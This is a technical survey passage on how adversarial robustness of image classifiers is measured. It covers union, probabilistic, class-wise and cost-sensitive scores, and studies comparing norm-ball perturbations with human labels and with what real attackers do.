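At the smaller sizes, the 2022 method ranks above the 2019 one by average but below it by union. At the larger sizes it ranks last by both scores, mainly because its L2 accuracy is only 25.5%. It also has the highest clean accuracy there, 83.5% against 74.9% for the S2O network. S2O ranks first by both scores at both sets of sizes, but it leads the method it builds on by only 0.8 points of union accuracy at the smaller sizes and 0.4 at the larger ones. Retraining with a different random seed might reverse a lead that small.

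A union score still depends on the size chosen for each norm. At the smaller sizes, the union accuracy of all four networks equals their L1 accuracy, so the other two norms have no effect on the ranking. The infinity norm could not have affected it, because a perturbation that moves every value by 2/255 has an L2 size of 0.43, so the L2 ball of 0.5 contains the whole infinity-norm ball. At the larger sizes, L2 is the hardest norm for every method, and the union accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the L2 accuracy. Papers that report a union score should therefore also give the accuracy in each norm, so that readers can see which norm determines the score.

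*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports results on datasets with more classes for a network that sends each image to one or more specialised sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, the network reached a union accuracy of 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%. It also had the highest accuracy in each of the three norms on ImageNet-100, so it would rank first there by average accuracy across the norms too.

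## What one number hides inside the ball and across the data

Even with the norm and perturbation size fixed, robust accuracy does not show how much of the epsilon ball around an image is misclassified. An image counts as a failure whether the classifier is wrong on a third of the ball or on one point in a million. The score is also an average over the test images, so it does not show whether the failures are spread evenly or fall mostly on one class.

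### The share of the ball that fails

Two classifiers can both have a robust accuracy of zero but make errors at very different rates under random noise. Suppose a car's camera takes 30 frames a second, and noise moves each frame to a random point in its ball. A classifier that is wrong on a third of every ball makes ten errors a second, while one that is wrong on a millionth of every ball makes an error about once every nine hours.

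Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring this share. For an input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$ drawn at random from the ball, it is

$$I(x)=P_\delta\big(\text{the prediction at }x+\delta\text{ differs from the prediction at }x\big)$$

The share of perturbations that change the prediction can be far too small to estimate by counting errors among random draws. Webb and colleagues instead used multi-level splitting, a method from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. It starts with, say, 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the tenth that come closest to changing the prediction. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the cutoff for that tenth, and again keeps the closest tenth. If it selects a tenth 12 times and 30% of the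 final set change the prediction, the estimated share is $0.1^{12}\times 0.3$, or $3\times10^{-13}$. Simple sampling would need about three trillion draws to find one such error.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 of its properties, of which 172 could be violated. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Simple sampling with ten billion draws took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the 172 violations.

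They also tracked an MNIST network during certified training at perturbation sizes up to 0.1. The share of the ball that failed shrank at size 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to grow again after about 20 passes through the data.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends the measure from single inputs to a whole network by averaging over the data as well.

### Tolerating a small share of errors

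Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned the failing share into an accuracy score. They chose a tolerance $\rho$ and counted an image as correct if the classifier is right on at least $1-\rho$ of its ball:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=P_{(x,y)}\Big(P_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)\text{ predicts }y\big)\ge 1-\rho\Big)$$

The choice of tolerance can change which classifier ranks first. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, one linear classifier averages 100 weak features and another uses a single strong one. The classifiers' scores at an infinity-norm $\epsilon$ of 0.4 are as follows.

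| Measure | Averaging | Strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on random perturbations | 97.4% | 95% |
| Right on at least 90% of the ball | 95.6% | 95% |
| Right on at least 99% of the ball | 92.8% | 95% |
| Right on the whole ball (robust accuracy) | 2.3% | 95% |

The averaging classifier is ahead at a tolerance of 10% and behind at 1%, but even at 1% it scores 92.8%, compared with a robust accuracy of 2.3%.

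Robey and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Their training method, PRL, draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst few. The table compares PRL with other methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DALE is an earlier adversarial training method by Robey and others.

| Training method | Clean | Under PGD | Right on 90% of the ball | Right on 99% of the ball |
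|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| TRADES | 80.4% | 48.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| PRL | 93.8% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

PRL ranks last under attack but first on both probabilistic scores. Standard training beats all three adversarial methods at a tolerance of 10%, and still beats TRADES at 1%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, TRADES has the highest accuracy under PGD of any method tested, at 54.9%. At a tolerance of 1%, however, it scores 83.8%, compared with 89.4% for standard training.

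Checking a tolerance of 1% on one image takes little computation. If a classifier is wrong on more than 1% of the ball, the chance that 299 random draws all miss the errors is below 5%. A tolerance of one in a million would need about three million draws for the same confidence. *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (Mu, 2024) proposed a measure of probabilistic robustness based on hypothesis testing and added it to TorchAttacks, a software library of attacks.

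### How far random noise is from the worst case

A network can classify 99% of the points in the ball correctly and still fail under almost every attack, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out. In $d$ dimensions, this gives an attacker an advantage of about $\sqrt d$ over random noise.

Fawzi measured the gap between worst-case and random noise in 2015 with classifiers that tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, after scaling each image to length 1. For a linear classifier, the average L2 distance to the decision boundary was 0.08, but random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 before 1% of noise directions changed the prediction. That is longer than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit, 0.72. The noise was about 12 times as long as the distance to the boundary, which matches the theoretical ratio for 784 pixels, $\sqrt{784}/2.33$, where 2.33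 is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds 1% of the time. A more flexible classifier, based on third-degree polynomials, had a similar ratio, 2.51 to 0.24.

For infinity-norm balls, the ratio depends more on the classifier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) showed that for a linear classifier the ratio is roughly proportional to $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$. This quotient is 1 for the strong-feature classifier and 10 for the averaging one, which explains why random noise and attacks rank the two differently. For weights in a random direction, the quotient is about $0.8\sqrt d$, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

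The same arithmetic shows that a classifier can be wrong on only a tiny fraction of the ball and still be easy to attack. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images to be right on 99% of an L2 ball of radius 0.5 around an image, its decision boundary need only be about 0.021 from the image. To be right on all but a billionth of the ball, the boundary need only be about 0.054 away, which is about a ninth of the distance an attacker can move the image.

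Robey and colleagues used this effect to prove an advantage of their measure. With two bell-shaped classes of equal width and any fixed positive tolerance, the error of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier approaches the lowest possible clean error as the dimension grows. The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore disappears, but only because the robustness requirement becomes so weak.

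An attacker can do far better than random noise without full control of the image. For linear classifiers, Fawzi showed in 2016 that an attacker limited to a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum distance. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the perturbation is about ten times the minimum distance, which may still be hard to see.

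### Between the average loss and the largest loss

For losses other than the 0-1 loss, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), defined a family of measures with a parameter $q$:

$$R_q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}\right]$$

When $q$ is 1, the measure is the average loss under random perturbations. As $q$ grows, high losses dominate the inner average, and for a continuous loss the measure approaches adversarial risk. For example, if the loss is 10 on part of a ball and 0.1 on the rest, increasing $q$ gives the part with loss 10 more influence on the inner average.

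| Part of the ball with a loss of 10 | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.10 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 10 |
| One third | 3.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10 |

Simple sampling is unreliable at large $q$ because it can miss the rare highest losses, which makes the estimate too low. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampler that follows the gradient and gradually shifts towards perturbations with a higher loss. At $q=1000$, 500 random draws per image gave an estimate of 1.22 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, while the sampler gave a better estimate of 4.99. These are the sampler's results for three CIFAR-10 networks at an infinity-norm $\epsilon$ of 0.03.

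| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| With random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The adversarially trained network ranks last at $q=1$, second at $q=10$ and first from $q=100$ onwards. Some of this change in rank may come from differences in the networks' confidence, because the table compares losses and not error rates.

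For the standard network, even $q=1000$ gives a value far below the loss that PGD finds. If a single image has a value of 5 at $q=1000$, perturbations that cause a loss of 10 or more can fill at most $(5/10)^{1000}$ of its ball, or about $10^{-301}$. PGD can still find regions this small because it follows the gradient to them. A moderate $q$ therefore discounts very rare errors rather than approximating the worst case. Choosing $q$ is also hard because, as Robey and colleagues point out, no particular value corresponds to a known level of robustness, whereas a tolerance of 1% has a plain meaning.

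### Adversarial sparsity

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, kept the attacker but restricted where it can search. For the infinity norm, their method starts at a random corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved up or down by the full $\epsilon$. The attacker may then change only the first $m$ values in a random order. Adversarial sparsity is the average number of values the attacker needs:

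$$\text{sparsity}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{m:\text{changing the first }m\text{ values can cause an error}\}\big]$$

Olivier and Raj averaged over 100 random corners and orders per image, running PGD repeatedly for each one to narrow down the smallest $m$ that works. A higher sparsity means successful perturbations are rarer. For L2, they instead measured how far the attacker must turn from a random direction to find an error. The angle was about 10 degrees for a standard network and 32 degrees for an adversarially trained one.

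If $k$ of the $2^n$ corners cause an error and they are scattered at random, sparsity varies roughly as $n-\log_2 k$. A sparsity of 57 would mean that about one corner in $2^{57}$, or $10^{17}$, causes an error. Real adversarial examples can cluster, so sparsity is only a rough guide to how many there are.

The table gives their results for the infinity norm on CIFAR-10, at an $\epsilon$ of about 8/255. The WideResNet's training also used data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training images.

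| Network | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 0% | 57 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training | 65.8% | 202 |

Of the networks Olivier and Raj tested in this norm, the WideResNet has the highest accuracy but the lowest sparsity of those with adversarial training. This does not show that it is worse in any respect, because sparsity is averaged only over images on which an attack succeeds. Suppose a network has sparsities of 100, 200, 300 and 400 on four images. If better training makes the last two fully robust and leaves the others unchanged, the average over the remaining vulnerable images falls from 250 to 150. Olivier and Raj suggest this explanation.

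They also mention giving robust images the maximum sparsity, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The WideResNet would then score about 2,090 and the adversarially trained ResNet about 1,600, so the ranking would again match the ranking by accuracy. But the maximum is so much larger than the measured values that the score would add little information beyond robust accuracy.

Sparsity is more informative when two networks both have a robust accuracy of zero. Compressing images as JPEGs before classifying them raised the standard ResNet's sparsity from 57 to 81, although attacks still fooled it on every image. Reducing the number of colour levels, another old defence, raised sparsity only to 60. Olivier and Raj concluded that JPEG compression removes some adversarial examples, whereas reducing colour levels mainly hides them from weak attacks. Neither defence raised sparsity in L2, however.

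### Whether rare errors matter

Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every image. Its robust accuracy would still be zero, but it might help where attacks are harder to carry out than in research, or when combined with a defence that removes other perturbations. This is a good reason to use sparsity while developing a defence. They accept that robust accuracy should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

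An attacker who follows gradients can easily find an error even if it fills little of the ball. Suppose a classifier is wrong throughout a cube half as wide as the ball in every direction. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, this cube fills $2^{-784}$ of the ball, or about $10^{-236}$. Webb and colleagues treated any share below about $10^{-109}$ as zero, so their measure would miss this error. They acknowledge that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are when there is an effective adversary.

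When perturbations arise by chance, the share of them that cause errors is the better measure, and robust accuracy can be badly misleading. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues tested is 1.3% accurate under PGD but 91.3% accurate on random perturbations of the same maximum size. DALE is 84.7% accurate on random perturbations, although it is far more accurate than the standard network under attack.

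### Which classes fail

Robust accuracy can also differ greatly between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack at 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 93% | 67% |
| Cat | 65% | 17% |

The gap between the classes is 28 points without an attack and 50 points with one. With 1,000 test images per class, the 95% margin of sampling error under attack is at most 3 points for either class, so chance cannot explain the difference.

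Two classifiers can have the same overall score but very different results by class. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of images from two classes. Classifier A has a robust accuracy of 70% on both, while B has 95% on class 1 and 45% on class 2.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half from each class | 70% | 70% |
| 80% of inputs from class 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 80% of inputs from class 2 | 70% | 55% |
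| Worst class | 70% | 45% |

If inputs arrive in the same proportions as in the test set, and all errors do equal harm, the average is the right measure and the two classifiers are equally good. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but few applications receive inputs that evenly. If the real proportions are known, we can weight the class accuracies by them, as in the middle rows.

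The worst class matters most when the attacker chooses the class, because someone who wants to disguise one kind of object does not care how well the classifier handles the others. An attacker who can also choose the exact image can submit one on which the classifier fails, so neither A nor B offers much protection against that attacker.

### When some mistakes cost more

Mistakes can also differ in the harm they do. Classifying malicious software as harmless is usually worse than the reverse. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, represented this with a cost matrix, in which $C_{yj}$ is the cost if an attacker makes an input of class $y$ look like class $j$. Their measure, the robust cost, is

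$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\ne y_i} C_{y_i j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\text{no certificate rules out class }j\text{ for input }i\big]$$

where $N$ counts only inputs from classes for which at least one mistake has a cost.

In a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless programs, classifier A is vulnerable on 30 of each kind, while classifier B is vulnerable on 10 malicious and 50 harmless ones. If certificates cover all the other programs, both classifiers have a robust accuracy of 70%. But if missing a malicious program has a cost of 10 and a false alarm has a cost of 1, A's robust cost is (300 + 30)/200, or 1.65, and B's is (100 + 50)/200, or 0.75. If both types of error had the same cost, the classifiers would also tie on robust cost.

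Zhang and Evans also define a simpler version, in which each kind of mistake either matters or does not. The error is then the share of relevant inputs for which certificates fail to rule out at least one mistake that matters. If only missed malicious programs matter, this error is 30% for A and 10% for B.

With more than two classes, the robust cost adds up all the mistakes an attacker might cause on an input, although the attacker can cause only one at a time. If three wrong classes are possible, with costs of 1, 2 and 5, the input contributes 8 to the total. The most harm an attacker could do is 5. Adversarial risk handles this correctly if we use the cost matrix as the loss:

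$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} C_{y,\,\hat y(x+\delta)}\right]$$

where $\hat y(x+\delta)$ is the predicted class and correct predictions cost nothing. Unequal costs therefore need no new definition of adversarial risk, only a different loss. But this loss may rank classifiers differently from robust accuracy, as it does for A and B.

The robust cost relies on certificates, so it is an upper bound on the true cost. Like certified accuracy, it depends on the proof method.

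Zhang and Evans trained networks by adding a penalty for costly mistakes to the ordinary loss. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this substantially reduced the cost-sensitive robust error compared with training against all mistakes equally, and clean accuracy stayed about the same. They had to invent the costs because neither dataset has an obvious security use. A public leaderboard would also have to invent them, so equal weights are a reasonable default. If the leaderboard also published how often attacks turn each class into each other class (90 figures for CIFAR-10), users could estimate results for their own costs.

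## Whether a norm ball matches human judgement and real attacks

Robust accuracy is a fair score only if people would give every image in an epsilon ball the same label as the original. Using the score to measure security also assumes that attackers stay inside the ball. Researchers have found exceptions to both assumptions.

### How far apart the classes are

If two images of different classes are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, the balls around them overlap, so no classifier can be right throughout both. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest infinity-norm distance between images of different classes in several datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table compares half of each distance, the radius at which balls around the closest pair touch, with perturbation sizes from the literature.

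| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance | Usual $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) | 2/255 to 8/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) | 4/255 |

At these sizes, no two balls from different classes overlap. Traffic signs leave the least room, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, which is routine for MNIST, would be too large for them. Risse and colleagues write that any CIFAR-10 classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.25, but this trade-off starts at half the distance between the closest images from different classes.

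The figures for these three datasets come from samples of 10,000 images, and the smallest distance can only shrink as a sample grows. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used the full training sets and found smallest distances of 0.74 for MNIST, 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Balls around SVHN images therefore start to overlap at a radius of about 12/255. They calculated the SVHN distance after removing three of the 73,257 training images: two copies of one picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy image.

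Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier can be right throughout every ball by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Accuracy and robustness therefore need not conflict on such data. The distribution Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a conflict has no such gap, because its features follow overlapping bell curves.

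Nobody can build this classifier for photographs, because it needs every possible image of each class and a dataset has only a sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting, narrowed the gap.

Distances within a dataset are only a rough guide to when people would label a picture differently. The dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, so a picture of another class may be much closer than the nearest one in the dataset. The infinity norm also measures only the largest change to any pixel. A distance of 0.88 on MNIST means at least one pixel changes from almost black to almost white, or the reverse. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can change a pixel that much while leaving the digit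 the same.

### Small changes that alter the true class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for these closer pictures in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used invariance attacks, which alter an image so that people give it a new label while the classifier keeps its old prediction.

Their automated attack takes an MNIST digit, finds the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and uses that image to guide how it alters the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

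| Infinity-norm limit | Automated attack succeeded | Hand-made attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People can therefore see a different digit after a change of 0.3, a standard perturbation size for MNIST, even though the closest training images of different classes are more than 0.7 apart.

Robust networks did worse on these images than an undefended one. Among images that changed people's answers at a limit of 0.3, the undefended network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The samples are small, but the result held for every robust network in the comparison.

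Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that another group had certified as 87% accurate at an $\epsilon$ of 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, and its labels matched people's 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time. The certificates are mathematically correct, but robust accuracy counts an unchanged prediction as a success even when the image now shows a different digit.

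Changing $\epsilon$ would not solve the problem. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true class of $x$. Some harmless changes, such as a small shift, are larger than this. A ball with $\epsilon$ below $\epsilon^*(x)$ leaves those changes out, so a classifier can be right throughout the ball and still fail on them. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball contains an image whose true class has changed, and a classifier that keeps its prediction throughout the ball is wrong about that image.

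Both problems would disappear with a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with it we could label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

They also trained networks at a range of perturbation sizes and found that agreement with people fell as $\epsilon$ rose. Even networks trained at sizes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than an undefended one. Test accuracy does not reveal this because MNIST digits are so uniform that crude cues work well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of 0.4, but would mean little for handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during training improved agreement with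 people, though networks trained at large $\epsilon$ still did worse than the undefended one.

### The Voronoi-epsilon measure

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, proposed a way to use large perturbation sizes without overlapping balls. Their attacker must stay within $\epsilon$ of the original image and also closer to it than to any other image in the dataset. The set of points closest to a given image is called its Voronoi cell, so the score is

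$$A_{\text{Vor}}(\epsilon)=P\big(f(x')\text{ predicts }y\text{ for all }x'\in B(x,\epsilon)\cap\text{Vor}(x)\big)$$

where $B(x,\epsilon)$ is the epsilon ball and $x$ is a random image from the dataset.

Suppose a dataset has one point of class A at (1, 1) and one of class B at (2, 1). With an L2 $\epsilon$ of 1, each ball contains the other point, so any classifier that gets both points right has a robust accuracy of zero. Under the Voronoi rule, an attacker must stay on the starting point's side of the line halfway between the two points, so a classifier with its boundary on that line has a robust accuracy of 100%.

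If $\epsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between any two images in the dataset, the extra rule excludes nothing and the score equals robust accuracy. Kim and colleagues proved that, as $\epsilon$ grows without limit, the best possible classifier copies the label of the nearest image in the dataset. Any other classifier that does as well can differ from it only at points where two or more images tie for nearest.

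At large $\epsilon$, the measure favours classifiers that agree with a nearest-neighbour rule based on pixel distance. This is a drawback for photographs, because the rule can treat a shifted object as a different one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover how well a classifier handles new images.

The rule does not prevent invariance attacks either. An MNIST training image altered by 0.3 is still more than 0.43 away from every training image of another class. The measure still counts the original label as correct, even if people now see a different digit.

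### People and attacked photographs

Perturbation limits are usually much smaller for photographs than for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the standard limit of 8/255.

They used the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their record network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

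On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Every person did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly:

$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}\approx 90.5\%$$

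The raters also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, so the attack does not account for all of the missing 9.5 points.

In a second calculation, Bartoldson and colleagues tried to isolate the images that the attack had spoiled. They called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. On 39% of those, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had created a recognisable object of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

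A classifier that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on every image whose ball contains an image people label differently. If the 727 judgements are right, its robust accuracy could be at most about 93%. The true limit may be lower, because AutoAttack was designed to fool a network, and an attack aimed at people might find class-changing perturbations for more of the images.

Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible holds only for classifiers that agree with people. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes are far more than twice 8/255, so by the theorem of Yang and colleagues, some classifier would score 100% on the test set. It would get the last few points by keeping the original label on pictures that no longer match it. A score well above 93% could therefore indicate excessive invariance.

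Current networks are far from that range. Of the record network's 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on images that stayed valid, so most of its robust error is real mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. But they removed only images on which their own network had failed, so the new score is not comparable with other networks' scores on the full set. A fair comparison would need people to check the attacked images for each network, with more than three raters, preferably from outside the research team.

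### Images that divide robust networks

The attacked CIFAR-10 images all started as photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether robust networks agree with people on images that need not be close to any photograph.

They chose four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255 in the infinity norm. Two were convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two were transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they looked for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car".

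The images came from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The search started with random numbers, generated 22 candidate pictures at a time, and shifted towards those where both networks gave their assigned classes a high probability. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The search produced three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total.

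Sixty people judged 168 images each, with ten people judging each image. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table gives each network's agreement with people on the images designed to make it disagree with another network.

| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 4/255 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
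| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The viewers were not guessing, because the majority choice of the other nine predicted a viewer's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, each network agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. A second score, which also used the viewers' confidence and the strength of the networks' preferences, showed a weak positive relationship for the two convolutional networks.

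The average of 50% follows from the design, because the two target networks give opposite answers for each image and every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. A single network could still have done much better than the other three. In simulations where one network's preferences determined the human answers, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on its own target images. No network stood out like this in the real experiment, though one that closely matched human judgement probably would have.

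Networks that were not used to create an image provide better evidence of the general gap. On images designed for other pairs, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images and found agreement of 60.7% to 73.2%. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

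Robust accuracy did not correlate significantly with agreement with people across the 17 networks. Reznik and colleagues used two measures of agreement and correlated each with network size, clean accuracy, and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The networks also differed in their training data and methods, which could hide the effect of robustness.

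Robust accuracy covers only images within 4/255 of a test photograph, and the search could produce images far from all of them, so these disagreements are not failures of robustness within the ball. A network could correctly classify every image in the ball around every ImageNet photograph and still classify a generated lion as a race car. Reznik and colleagues make the same distinction and conclude that researchers should measure robustness and agreement with people separately.

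Adversarial training may still bring networks closer to human judgement than ordinary training does. The experiment included no ordinary networks, so it did not test this. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan and others, which used images that robust and non-robust networks classified differently in MNIST and CIFAR-10 tasks. People tended to agree with the robust network.

### Rotations, patches and corruptions

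Many changes that leave an object recognisable are outside the usual infinity-norm ball. A slight rotation moves the edges of objects in a photograph, so some pixels change a lot. A sticker that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes at most 75 of its 3,072 values, but it may change each of them by much more than the usual limit of 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore gives no bound on how often either change causes an error.

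Adversarial risk can cover such changes if we replace the ball with another set. For rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, the robust error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\theta|\le 10^\circ}\ \ell_{0\text{-}1}\big(f(\text{rotate}(x,\theta)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Mangal and colleagues point to certificates for rotations, where the limit is on the angle instead of the pixel changes, and argue that research on norm balls provides the foundation for work on other perturbations. This is a good argument for norm-ball methods, but a network that scores well on one set of perturbations may still fail on another.

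In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its infinity-norm limit of 0.3. Their attack could change background pixels by any amount but could not change the digit or a two-pixel margin around it. The digits were still readable, but the defence's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across each image in a random direction, which required no knowledge of the network. The median number of tries before an error was six.

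Mangal and colleagues cite two papers in which improving norm-ball robustness also improved robustness to other perturbations, but Tramèr and colleagues cite three in which it reduced robustness to other small perturbations. An infinity-norm score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the perturbation of interest directly.

Corruptions such as blur, fog and sensor noise arise without an attacker. Croce and colleagues gave them a separate table on RobustBench instead of using norm-ball scores to judge robustness to them. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites three studies that found a trade-off between corruption robustness and clean accuracy.

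There is better evidence that norm-ball robustness carries over to new kinds of images. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues trained robust networks on images from several domains and tested them on a domain they had not seen. Both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy carried over. The similarity between the new images and the training images, measured by FID, did not predict how well they carried over. These tests changed the source of the images but not the type of attack, so they do not show that the networks would resist rotations or patches.

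### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues argued that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. They sorted attackers by what an altered input must preserve and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |
| A message or function | spam that still advertises, or malicious software that still runs |
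| A normal appearance | a disguise that security guards do not notice |
| The content of a particular item | a pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| The exact appearance of a particular item | no convincing example found |

Small infinity-norm perturbations best fit the last row. People who pirate a broadcast can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there may be no original to measure a distance from.

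The most common example in research papers was a stop sign with changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both are easier than computing a perturbation, and they work in any lighting and from any viewing angle. A safe car must cope with missing signs even without an attacker, since wind can also blow signs over.

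An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images, hoping the classifier gets one wrong. Fooling the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues this way with random test images would take about 21 tries on average after ordinary training, but only about 8 after adversarial training, because that training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images.

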